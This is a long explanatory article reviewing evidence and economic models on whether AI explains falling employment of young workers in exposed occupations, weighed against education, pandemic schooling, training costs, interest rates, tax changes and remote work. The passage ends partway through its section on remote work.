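Older software followed rules that programmers wrote, so it couldn't do things that nobody knew how to explain. Language models learn from examples instead of explicit rules. A model predicts the next word in a huge number of texts, and the training process adjusts it after each error. The texts include textbooks, but also arguments between engineers on internet forums, interview transcripts and corrections to computer code, where skilled people show what they do without necessarily explaining it.

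Developers then train models further by having them attempt tasks and scoring the results, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. This training makes the models more likely to repeat whatever led to good scores. It is more like a junior employee learning on the job than like someone reading a textbook.

The call-center study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggests that AI can learn tacit skill from records of people's work. The AI assistant had learned from the firm's past customer chats, including those of its best agents. Novices may have gained the most from it because it passed on what the best agents knew but nobody had written in a manual. If so, the firm could also use AI with that knowledge to handle some chats without novices.

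Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Models have improved considerably since then. However, the tasks in the test were already defined, and experience often helps most in deciding what needs doing.

People still contribute something when they work with AI. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, users who knew more about a task had more success, but most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users. The knowledge that complements AI may therefore take months or a few years to acquire, not decades. That would fit the age pattern in the Stanford study, where the differences between more and less exposed occupations shrink quickly after age 25.

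This evidence suggests that whether people can explain a skill may matter less than whether they leave a record of using it and whether someone can quickly judge the result. A call center stores every chat and soon finds out whether the customer had to call back. A consultant who spends ten years earning a client's trust leaves few records, and it can take years to learn whether the consultant's advice was good.

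On this view, AI could learn customer service even though the job relies partly on tacit knowledge, and experienced workers may not stay safe for long in jobs where the work is recorded in detail. The second prediction differs from the original theory's. Researchers could test it with payroll data by comparing experienced workers in occupations where work is recorded in more detail with those in occupations where it is recorded in less.

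Nobody has 20 years' experience of using AI, so this practical skill could have given young people an advantage. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues remark that software developers may be more likely to learn it at work than in their university courses. According to the Big Think interview, the AI researcher Andrew Ng told Brynjolfsson that universities had not taught many junior developers to use basic AI coding tools.

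### Comparing occupations with similar education

Occupations with many graduates should suffer most if AI replaces what people learn in college, but also if something else has gone wrong in the market for graduates. To see how much of the employment difference is related to education, Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by the share of their workers who had a college degree in a 2017 national survey. They then held this grouping constant in a regression comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI.

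No other control they tried weakened the result as much. The table shows employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles relative to the least exposed one, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| | Without the education control | With the education control |
|---|---|---|
| Quintile 5, firms observed since 2018 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| Quintile 4, firms observed since 2018 | −14.5 | −6.5 |
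| Quintile 5, firms observed since 2021 | −19.3 | −5.9 |
| Quintile 4, firms observed since 2021 | −16.4 | −3.4 |

The difference for the most exposed quintile shrinks by half among firms observed since 2018 and by more than two-thirds in the larger set of firms. Only the 9.1-point estimate remains statistically significant, and only at the 10% level.

The estimates also become much less certain. In the larger set of firms, the 5.9-point estimate is consistent with anything from a 21-point disadvantage to a 9-point advantage for the most exposed quintile. This is because exposure and education are closely related. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain no graduate occupations with little exposure to compare with the highly exposed ones. The data can't reliably separate the difference between quintiles from education, so the control does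 not show that the difference has disappeared.

Whether we should use this control at all depends on what education represents. Imagine that 80% of young workers in the most exposed quintile are in graduate occupations, and that none in the least exposed quintile are. Employment falls by 10% in every graduate occupation and grows by 10% in every other occupation. The changes are then:

Most exposed: 0.8 × (−10%) + 0.2 × 10% = −6%

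Least exposed: +10%

The difference between more and less exposed occupations is 16 percentage points, but it drops to zero when we compare only occupations with similar education, whether graduate or non-graduate.

Zero is the right estimate of AI's effect if graduate employment fell for reasons unrelated to AI, such as firms having hired too many graduates during the pandemic. Education is then a rival cause that happens to affect the same occupations as AI. But AI itself might have reduced graduate employment by taking over work that relies on what colleges teach. Education would then be the channel through which AI affects jobs, and controlling for it would remove the effect we want to measure. The employment figures can't distinguish these two cases because they would be the same in both.

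Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore give a range, which in their main sample runs from 9 points with the control to 18 without it. They prefer the larger figure if education mostly indicates how much of an occupation's work AI can automate, and the smaller one if education mostly reflects separate shocks to educated workers. The range is a reasonable way to present the uncertainty, but 9 points is not a minimum for the effect of AI, because other causes could account for some of the remaining difference too.

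Controlling for the share of graduates also makes the relationship between codified knowledge and slower growth in young employment statistically insignificant, but the relationship between tacit knowledge and faster growth for experienced workers remains. The theory therefore has somewhat better support as an explanation of why older workers did well than of why young workers did badly, which is the main thing it needs to explain. Even the result for experienced workers could reflect growing demand for managers, nurses or skilled trades.

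The researchers write in their summary that the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge "appears important." For young workers, the index can't yet separate reliance on codified knowledge from having many graduates.

### Occupations with few graduates

A similar gap between more and less exposed occupations appears where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, and there it extends to workers up to age 30. Employment in these occupations rose overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap much clearer there than in occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, where employment fell overall with little difference between the more and less exposed.

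Exposure to AI makes the clearest difference in occupations with few graduates, which is surprising if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college. The exposed occupations in this group probably include bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks, who don't usually need a degree to do their jobs well.

The theory can still hold if codified knowledge includes written procedures, as it does in the researchers' definition. A bank teller follows rules about identification, deposits and suspicious transactions, and a model can learn these rules from a manual. But a new teller can also learn many of them within weeks. The theory would then be less about young people's education and more about how closely a job follows written instructions, which makes it similar to the explanation based on routine tasks.

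It would also help explain why the difference reaches older workers. If a job can be learned quickly, a 29-year-old may know little more than a 23-year-old, and so have little extra protection. The 2025 versions of the study also said that tacit knowledge may help less in occupations where experience brings few rewards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

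But the age limit has changed between versions. In November 2025, with data through that September, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in occupations with few graduates diverged among workers up to age 40. With data through June 2026, it diverged only up to age 30. If AI were gradually reaching more experienced workers, the limit should have risen. The researchers had also improved their data processing by then, so the earlier result may have depended partly on the old method. Either way, the finding that experience does little to protect these workers now seems less certain.

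The small difference among high-graduate occupations is also hard to interpret. None of them are in the least exposed quintile, and so few are in quintile 2 that the researchers combined it with quintile 3. They therefore compared highly exposed occupations with moderately exposed ones, which should produce a smaller difference even if AI matters. AI may also have affected graduate work in general, including occupations with only moderate exposure scores. Or graduate employment may have fallen for reasons that have little to do with exposure.

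### Schooling during the pandemic

The disruption of schools and colleges during the COVID-19 pandemic is one possible shock to educated workers. Firms may have hired fewer young people because these applicants had learned less, and this could matter more for accountants than for cleaners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues support the claim that learning suffered with a review of test results, which found gains in math but a stalled recovery in reading.

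The timing of the school closures fits this explanation fairly well. Workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were 19 to 23 when schools closed in March 2020, so nearly all had finished high school and many had finished college. Those aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 15 to 19 when schools closed. The share of this age group whose high school education was disrupted therefore grew during the study, as did the employment gap. The explanation also accounts for the difference between age groups, because experienced workers had left school long before the closures.

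The difference between more and less exposed occupations is clearest where few workers have a degree. This counts against the simplest version of the education explanation, in which employers avoid badly prepared graduates, because exposure would then matter most in occupations that require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that worse education can't fully explain their findings. It could still be a partial cause, because people without degrees also missed school, and office clerks and customer service agents need to read and write well.

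The researchers have become more cautious about this. In 2025, Chandar told Big Think that the results were similar for people who did and did not go to college. But the study compares occupations that have many graduates with occupations that have few, and doesn't follow individual graduates and non-graduates. In the August 2026 revision, the researchers name pandemic schooling as a plausible contributor.

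The pandemic may also have made young people easier for AI to replace. In *The Canary in the Classroom*, Robbins responds to the first version of the study from the perspective of a university dean. Robbins argues that students who take most of their courses online can show that they have mastered codified knowledge but have fewer chances to develop judgment around other people. They also have fewer professors who know them well enough to call an employer and say they are reliable and willing to learn. In May 2022, Robbins was teaching college seniors how to shake hands at a job interview.

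If this is right, the pandemic and AI explanations are partly connected, because remote schooling left young people with less knowledge gained from experience just before AI made textbook knowledge easy to get. Robbins also blames automated hiring systems, which may miss qualities that a former teacher could describe.

The argument is plausible, but Robbins relies on experience in higher education and doesn't compare online and in-person students. Robbins would also need to explain why employment of people the same age grew by about 10% in less-exposed occupations. Perhaps personal recommendations matter less in those occupations. Researchers could test the idea by comparing graduates who entered the same occupation after studying mostly online with those who studied mostly in person. If Robbins is right, the online graduates should have lost more ground, particularly in exposed occupations.

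## Why firms may stop paying to train beginners

People gain much of their experience at an employer's expense. A new accountant makes mistakes that a senior colleague has to find and explain, and the colleague can't bill a client for that time. Firms have usually accepted the cost because beginners also do simple work, which helps pay for their training. If AI does that work more cheaply, a firm may decide that a beginner isn't worth training, even one who would have become a good accountant.

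### Paying for training with simple work

The American economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that firms hesitate to pay for training in general skills, which workers can take to another employer. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics, gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which has little reason to spend millions training analysts if JPMorgan can then hire them.

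Most beginners have no savings to pay for their own training, and a lender can't repossess skills if the borrower defaults. Instead, they work for less than their work would justify and learn the profession in return. According to Garicano, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for contract reviews by a first-year associate who accepts lower pay in exchange for training. Garicano's "AI-Becker problem" is that firms may stop training people because junior work no longer earns them anything, whether or not rivals poach the trainees.

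Suppose a beginner costs a firm $50,000 in pay and $15,000 in senior colleagues' time, and produces work worth $45,000 in the first year. The firm loses $20,000 that year. Later, the trained employee produces $30,000 more than the firm spends on them, so the firm gains $10,000 overall.

| | First-year work | First-year cost | Later surplus | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $45,000 | $65,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
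| AI lowers the value of first-year work | $30,000 | $65,000 | $30,000 | −$5,000 |
| AI also makes trained staff more productive | $30,000 | $65,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 |

In the second row, the firm doesn't hire. In the third, hiring is profitable again but riskier. Some beginners may leave after the first year, and the firm then loses the later surplus from them. Originally, the firm broke even if two-thirds of beginners stayed. Now it needs seven-eighths to stay, because it loses $35,000 on each beginner in the first year. AI can therefore make poaching a bigger worry even where training is still profitable.

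A beginner in the second row could make the hire worthwhile for the employer by accepting a little less than $45,000. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young hires. Perhaps employers would rather leave a job unfilled than offer less, or perhaps the value of junior work hasn't fallen as much as this explanation assumes.

### When training still pays

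Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two economic models to suggest why AI may affect beginners most. One is from *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025). Luis Rayo, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, had already worked with Garicano on why apprenticeships last so long.

The argument starts from the premise that an apprentice has no money and can't make a binding promise to pay later. Once fully trained, the apprentice can leave. The expert therefore passes on knowledge gradually and gets work in return. In an earlier Kellogg Insight article, Rayo says the master is "training you slowly on purpose."

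According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI changes this bargain in two ways. Apprentices have nothing to offer before they know more than AI, but a fully trained person may produce more with AI's help. Garicano and Rayo compare these effects using the "expertise leverage ratio," the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number (about 2.718), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

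A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. An apprentice works unpaid for T years and then produces X a year, and everyone discounts future money at a yearly rate r. The apprentice could leave at any time and earn the full value of the skills learned so far, so the expert can't teach too quickly. Leaving is no better than staying as long as the apprentice's output after t years is at most:

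X × e^(−r(T − t))

If the expert teaches as quickly as this limit allows, the apprentice's total output during training is worth the following to the expert today:

T × X × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the expert more years of free work, but the apprentice has to start at a lower level. The best length is 1/r years, during which the apprentice's output grows by a factor of e.

At a discount rate of 10%, training lasts ten years. If a fully trained person produces $200,000 a year, the expert begins by teaching the apprentice enough to produce about $74,000 a year. AI that can do only work below that level doesn't affect the bargain. If AI can do work above it, the expert has to teach more at the outset, which leaves less knowledge to exchange for the apprentice's work. The table assumes that AI doesn't reduce the value of any work above its own level.

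| Trained person's yearly output | AI's level | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | below $74,000 | above e | 10 | $736,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 6.9 | $693,000 |
| $200,000 | $150,000 | 1.33 | 2.9 | $432,000 |
| $200,000 | $190,000 | 1.05 | 0.5 | $97,000 |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | 2 | 6.9 | $1,386,000 |

The loss is small at first and becomes severe as AI approaches the level of a trained person. At some point, an apprentice is no longer worth the cost of recruiting and supervising, and the expert stops taking apprentices. Garicano and Rayo call this "wholesale career collapse."

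In the last row, training is worth more than before AI even though the ratio is below e, because the trained person's output has doubled. So while a ratio above e guarantees that training stays as profitable as before, firms may keep training even when the ratio is lower.

To apply the condition, we would need to know the ratio in real occupations. Kellogg Insight suggests that a company could compare the output of a highly trained employee using AI with the output of AI alone. The difference would be hard to measure for a lawyer or an accountant, and it could change with each new AI model.

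### Learning from weaker mentors

Enrique Ide of IESE Business School in Barcelona presents the second model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). The model deals less with how many beginners find work than with whom they learn from.

People in this model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices start out identical, and each becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. An expert's project needs N routine tasks, of which machines can do I, so the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. Knowledge spreads because the best experts each train more than one successor. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of:

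(N − I)^θ

The exponent θ is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. More automation means fewer novices for each expert, and so slower growth.

All the novices still find jobs. Less skilled experts, who previously couldn't hire at a profit, now hire the novices the best experts no longer need. Output rises at first, since machines do the automated tasks better and more experts are producing. But some novices now learn from weaker mentors, and later pass on less to their own novices.

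In Ide's numerical illustration, machines are twice as productive as novices, θ is 0.5, and automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth slows from about 30% to 10% a period, and output relative to an economy without the extra automation is:

1.68 × 0.84^t

Here t is the number of periods since the change. Output is 68% higher at first, about level after three periods and 16% lower after four. Ide's discount rate suggests periods of ten years, so the losses would take about three decades to outweigh the gains. Ide chose these values to show the mechanism, not to forecast what AI will do.

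In this model, private firms can automate too much because novices' wages can't fall below zero. Novices would pay to train with the best experts if they could borrow against future earnings. Since they can't, those experts ignore part of a training place's value when they replace it with a machine. Ide suggests this may help explain why fewer than 1% of applicants get internships at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, while acknowledging that firms also select for ability.

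The result reverses if automation saves experts enough time to run more projects and hire more novices in total. This is unlikely when machines are only slightly better than novices, or when the tasks novices still do take up most of the expert's attention. Automating work that teaches nothing does no harm to learning, so a firm may lose much less training by automating the filing of receipts than by automating the first draft of every contract.

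Some evidence suggests that mentors matter. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

But the model predicts that young people will move to different employers, not that fewer will work, so it doesn't directly explain the employment gap. Such moves could look like job losses in the ADP sample, since a graduate who joins a small company instead of a large one may be missing from the data. Ide mentions press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but notes that research on AI and junior employment doesn't yet track where these workers go.

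### Does this explain the fall in hiring?

Firms in the payroll data hired fewer beginners and kept the people they had already trained, as we would expect if training beginners no longer paid off. But payroll records don't show what a junior's work is worth, how many hours seniors spend teaching or what a firm expects to gain later. The records therefore can't show whether a firm no longer wants to pay for training or simply has less junior work.

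Data on turnover also count against training costs as the main reason for the fall in hiring. Separation rates among young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fallen since 2022, so firms are losing fewer of the people they train. That should have made training more attractive, so poaching is a poor explanation. For training to have become less worthwhile overall, the value of junior work or of trained workers would have to have dropped by enough to outweigh the better retention.

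The gap is also clearest in occupations where few workers have degrees, such as bank teller and office jobs. Many of these jobs take only weeks to learn, so a firm can recover the cost of training quickly. If the training bargain were the main cause, we would expect the gap to be largest in law, finance and other professions where training takes years. The evidence on graduate occupations is too weak to rule out a larger gap there, but the gap in occupations with few graduates still needs another explanation.

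Surveys of employers are mixed. *Is AI replacing entry level Gen Z workers?* (Tilo, 2026) reported that human resources leaders preferred investing in AI to hiring young graduates. In research cited by IBM and reported by IT Brief New Zealand, 37% of businesses intended to replace entry-level roles with AI. But *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes a report finding that most firms will continue to hire for entry-level jobs. These results may be compatible, because a firm can keep hiring beginners but hire fewer of them. They concern plans and preferences, though, and don't show that training costs are the reason for those plans and preferences.

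Training budgets would be more direct evidence, but a fall in total spending wouldn't be enough to support the explanation, because a firm that hires half as many beginners will probably spend less on training them anyway. Researchers would need to compare spending per beginner with the value of first-year work, before and after a firm adopted AI. If the explanation is right, hiring should fall most where that value dropped furthest below the cost of training.

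### Firms that plan to hire more beginners

Some large employers have announced that they will hire more beginners. In February 2026, IBM said it would triple its US entry-level hiring that year, including for software developers. According to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, said AI can do most of what the company's entry-level jobs involved two or three years earlier, so IBM is rewriting those jobs to include more work with customers and more oversight of AI.

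LaMoreaux also gave a longer-term reason, predicting in Fortune (2026) that the most successful companies in three to five years will be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring." On IBM's website, LaMoreaux warns that without beginners "the well simply dries up." Fortune also reports that McKinsey planned to increase its North American hiring by 12% in 2026, but that figure isn't limited to juniors.

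IBM is trying to raise two of the numbers in the invented example. Rewritten jobs should make first-year work more valuable, and a shortage of experienced people elsewhere would make trained staff worth more later. A large company that can offer a long career may also lose fewer trainees to rivals.

The announcements show that some managers expect training to be worth the money, but they are weak evidence of what firms in general will do. Tripling a small intake may add few jobs, and a plan announced in February doesn't show how many people started work. IBM also sells AI products and consulting, so it benefits when customers believe that AI and junior staff can work well together.

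### Will there be a shortage of experienced workers?

A hiring slump now doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of senior workers later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast, but many others have raised the question. In Huxiu, 冷眸 asks where senior employees will come from if firms want to hire only people who already have good judgment. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, made a similar point when he called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" (quoted in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

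Friebel and colleagues built a model in which a shortage corrects itself. Firms have a fixed amount of work, which juniors and seniors share, and some juniors become seniors each year. The number of seniors stays the same only if enough juniors move up to replace the seniors who leave.

In a hypothetical group of firms with 100 seniors, 10 seniors leave each year. Of every 100 juniors, 10 learn enough each year to become seniors, but 2 of those 10 leave, so only 8 move up. The firms therefore need 125 juniors to replace the seniors who leave. If a senior does as much work as two juniors, the 100 seniors and 125 juniors together do as much as 325 juniors.

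AI then makes everyone 25% more productive, so the same work now takes the equivalent of 260 juniors. The 100 seniors can do the work of 200 juniors, so the number of juniors falls from 125 to 60. With fewer juniors moving up, seniors gradually become scarcer and the firms hire more juniors. There are about 91 juniors after five years, and eventually 100 juniors and 80 seniors, the same ratio as before AI.

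So a modest rise in productivity can halve junior employment at first but have a much smaller effect in the long run. If the change is large enough, firms overshoot and alternate between having too few seniors and too many. Friebel and colleagues call the people who start their careers during the freeze a "lost cohort." Later cohorts benefit from the shortage of seniors, but the lost cohort may never catch up.

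In Ide's model, by contrast, the damage lasts because weaker mentors train weaker successors. Rayo describes an even worse scenario, in which AI closes the gap between floor and ceiling in most occupations and society starts to lose knowledge that only people had. Which of these scenarios is closest to the truth depends on whether firms that need experienced workers train them or compete for the few that exist, and every firm would prefer that its rivals pay for the training.

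It is too early to test these predictions with employment data. A graduate who couldn't find a job in 2023 would be only about 25 in 2026, so any shortage of people with ten years' experience would appear in the 2030s. An early sign might be faster pay growth for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that starting pay for older new hires rose modestly faster in exposed jobs, but this could also mean that AI had made those workers more productive. If AI can do senior work by the 2030s, firms may need fewer experienced people, so there might be no shortage even if firms train fewer beginners.

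Governments could pay part of the cost of training. Garicano mentions a scheme in Singapore that refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. In the invented example, a subsidy of just over $5,000 would be enough to make hiring profitable again. But some of the money would go to firms that would have hired the same people anyway.

### Can AI train beginners faster?

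AI might also make beginners cheaper to train. If it answered questions they would otherwise ask a senior colleague, and this cut the cost of senior time in the example from $15,000 to $8,000, the firm would gain $2,000 instead of losing $5,000. Beginners could also practice on simulated cases, where their mistakes would do no harm. A young lawyer might negotiate with an AI playing a difficult client.

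There is good evidence that AI improves beginners' performance. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) lists several studies besides the well-known call-center one. At Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 raised below-median consultants' scores for work quality by 43%. AI that helped taxi drivers find passengers benefited only the less skilled drivers, and narrowed the productivity gap between them and more skilled drivers by 14%.

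But these results measure how well people perform with AI's help, not what they have learned. A driver who follows an app to the next passenger may be no better at finding one without it. Friebel and colleagues cite an education study in which unrestricted access to AI improved students' immediate performance but lowered their scores on exams taken without it. They also note that AI can help workers gain skills faster when the setting supports learning, as in the call center. So how a firm uses AI in training probably matters as much as whether it uses AI at all.

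For some work, it may not matter if employees can't manage without AI, since they will always have it. It matters more if the firm wants them to catch AI's mistakes, because then they need to know something AI doesn't.

Faster learning doesn't necessarily create more junior jobs, either. In Garicano and Rayo's model, experts deliberately slow training to get more work from apprentices before they can leave. In Friebel and colleagues' model, firms need fewer juniors when each one becomes a senior sooner. If AI doubled the share of juniors who learn enough to move up each year, from 10% to 20%, the model's firms would need about 63 juniors for every 100 seniors, instead of 125. If the total amount of work stayed the same, the number of junior jobs would fall from 125 to about 77. But those jobs would open up more often because beginners would advance faster, so the number of people who get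 a first job would fall by less, if at all.

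## Explanations that do not start with AI

The explanations so far all assume that AI has changed what beginners are worth to a firm. But interest rates rose, technology companies cut back and remote work became permanent in the same few years, and any of these could have hurt young people in the same occupations. To replace AI as the main explanation, another cause would have to explain why young people in exposed occupations fell behind those in other occupations, why experienced workers in exposed occupations did not, and why the gap was still widening in June 2026. A cause that explains only one or two of these may still have contributed.

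### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 to reduce inflation, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms put off expansion and hire fewer people.

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, make the fullest case for this explanation in their report for EIG. Online job advertisements for the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out that November. Iscenko and Curto Millet see the fall in young workers' employment after its release as the delayed result of a hiring slowdown that had already begun.

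One explanation is that the occupations most exposed to AI suffered most because they are concentrated in the sectors most sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more than those for other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

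One explanation for the age difference is turnover. When hiring slows at every age, the youngest group shrinks first because it relies on new hires to replace workers who age out of it, while older groups also gain workers who age into them.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that AI could have affected employment so quickly. Among software engineers and customer service workers, nearly half of the decline in young employment had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for companies, until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Employees can use a chatbot even if their company hasn't adopted one, but it's hard to see how such use could have changed national hiring within half a year.

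Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation with data that Iscenko and Curto Millet had suggested. The data come from Gregor Zens and two other economists, who estimated how strongly employment in each occupation responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy. AI-exposed occupations were less sensitive to interest rates on average, with a correlation of about −0.33. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI.

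Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result. Employment of young workers in the quintile most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed quintile without the control, and 17.8 points with it. Young workers in exposed occupations also lost ground whether their occupation's sensitivity to rates was above or below average.

The test depends on the accuracy of the sensitivity estimates, which Zens and colleagues based on policy changes before 2020 that mostly affected industries producing goods. If the 2022 increases hurt software companies and banks in a new way, the control would largely miss it. In an earlier reply to their critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the estimates use broad occupational groups and don't distinguish workers by age. A junior analyst therefore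 gets the same score as the head of the department, even if firms cut junior posts first when money is tight. The test is evidence against the idea that AI-exposed jobs are the kind that higher interest rates have usually hurt, but it is weaker evidence about whether higher rates hurt them this time.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, compared unemployment claims with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Claims from occupations exposed to AI rose relative to others as the rate rose. Once the researchers accounted for this, they found no significant further change linked to exposure after ChatGPT's release. Leaving out the interest rate made AI appear to have a large effect over the same period. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming AI, but there was only one cycle of rate increases, so anything else that changed at the same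 pace, such as the end of the pandemic boom, would fit about as well. The claims also cover workers of all ages, and new graduates seldom qualify for benefits, so the result does little to explain why the young fared worse.

Sweden's central bank also started raising rates seven months before ChatGPT came out. A study described in ProMarket used that gap to separate the effect of higher rates from that of ChatGPT. It found little evidence in Swedish job advertisements that ChatGPT was to blame, though advertisements don't show who gets the job.

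Interest rates have most trouble explaining why the gap kept growing. They peaked in 2023, then held steady and later fell, yet the gap rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. A delay could account for some of this, because staff numbers adjust gradually. Suppose that firms cut young hiring in exposed occupations once, in November 2022, and then kept it at the lower level. If a share d of the group leaves or turns 26 each year, the gap after t years is:

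G × (1 − (1 − d)^t)

G is the size the gap eventually reaches. If the gap was 15% in July 2025, then with no further cut in hiring it would have grown by June 2026 to about 17.6% if d is 30%, but only to 16.3% if d is 50%. Delay could therefore explain between one and three of the four points, but only if hiring stayed just as low after rates came down. Interest rates thus explain the start of the decline better than its last two years.

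### Technology over-hiring and a tax change

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online, and many later decided they had hired too many people. Frank and colleagues note that job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply, as they would if firms were cutting back after a hiring boom.

US tax law changed at about the same time. Firms could previously deduct research spending, including software developers' salaries, from their taxable profit in the year they spent it. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Suppose a start-up earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers' pay. It would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct at most a fifth of the pay in the first year, leaving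 at least $800,000 in taxable profit. At the 21% corporate rate, it would owe at least $168,000 in tax despite having spent everything it earned. Frank and colleagues offer the tax change only as a hypothesis for the job losses, since they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of how many jobs it eliminated.

Both causes should affect technology most, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed technology jobs from the data in two ways. In the larger set of firms, the difference between the most and least exposed quintiles is 19.3 points for young workers. It is 19.0 points without computer occupations, and 16.6 without firms in the information sector and computer systems design. Technology firms may therefore have contributed a few points, but most of the difference remains without them.

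Excluding either computer occupations or technology firms leaves some of the technology slump in the data. The first sample still includes recruiters and support staff at software companies, and the second still includes programmers at banks and shops. Other industries could have over-hired too, but neither over-hiring nor the tax change explains well why bank tellers or receptionists would lose ground. The tax change also applied to experienced developers, whose higher salaries made them more expensive to keep, so it could explain the age difference only if firms responded by hiring less instead of dismissing people.

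Comparing jobs within the same firm removes the effects of interest rates and over-hiring, at least where these affect the whole firm equally. In the August 2026 revision, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile had fallen by about 7% since November 2022, relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firms. In the second most exposed quintile, it had fallen by about 10%. When the researchers include only larger firms, the estimate for the most exposed quintile is no longer statistically significant, but the estimate for the second most exposed quintile still is. Estimates for older workers are close to zero.

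These within-firm differences are much smaller than the 18 or 19 points across all firms, so troubles at particular firms may account for part of the larger figure. But the within-firm method would also remove some effects of AI if a firm that used it heavily cut its whole staff. The method therefore supports the finding that AI exposure matters for young workers within a firm, but it doesn't show how much of the total difference is due to AI.

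### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work makes beginners less attractive to hire because they are harder to train from a distance, while experienced people, who need less help, can work from home without much loss. A new employee at home can't easily ask the person at the next desk, so questions take longer to answer and mistakes take longer to find.

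Their model describes what a junior is worth to a firm:

value of a junior = (yearly surplus + λ × value of a senior) / (r + λ + δ)

The yearly surplus from a junior is the value of the junior's work minus their pay and the cost of senior colleagues' time. Juniors become seniors at rate λ and leave at rate δ, and r is the discount rate. Suppose a senior is worth $50,000 to the firm, r is 5% and δ is 25%. If juniors and seniors are equally hard to recruit, the junior share of hires is the value of a junior divided by the combined value of a junior and a senior.

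| | Yearly surplus | λ | Value of a junior | Junior share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the office | $2,000 | 20% | $24,000 | 32% |
| More supervision needed | −$1,000 | 20% | $18,000 | 26% |
| Slower learning | $2,000 | 15% | $21,100 | 30% |
| Both | −$1,000 | 15% | $14,400 | 22% |

Modest changes in supervision and learning can cut the junior share by almost a third, even if the firm adopts no new technology.

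Remote work and AI affect largely the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often employers offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. In a study that considers only AI, an effect of remote work could therefore look like an effect of AI.

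To separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, Lambert and Schindler used 407 million job advertisements and online résumés covering 243 million new hires from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI exposure alone, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.34 percentage points more in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed. When they also accounted for remote work, this difference shrank to 0.41 points. The estimate for remote work fell less, from 1.69 points to 1.42.

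Among firms with similar exposure to both remote work and AI, those that advertised remote jobs in 2021 or 2022 later shifted about one percentage point further away from beginners. This is better evidence than a ranking of occupations because it reflects which firms actually offered remote work. But firms choose whether to offer it, so the ones that did may differ in other ways.

In the Stanford data, remote work explains much less. Accounting for it reduces the difference between the most and least exposed quintiles from 17.9 points to 15.2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that young people lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, so remote work in those jobs can't explain their losses.

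They then repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll records and got the opposite result. The table gives the change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, for occupations one standard deviation higher on each measure. The résumé figures compare 2023–25 with the years before the pandemic, and the payroll figures compare 2025 with 2019.

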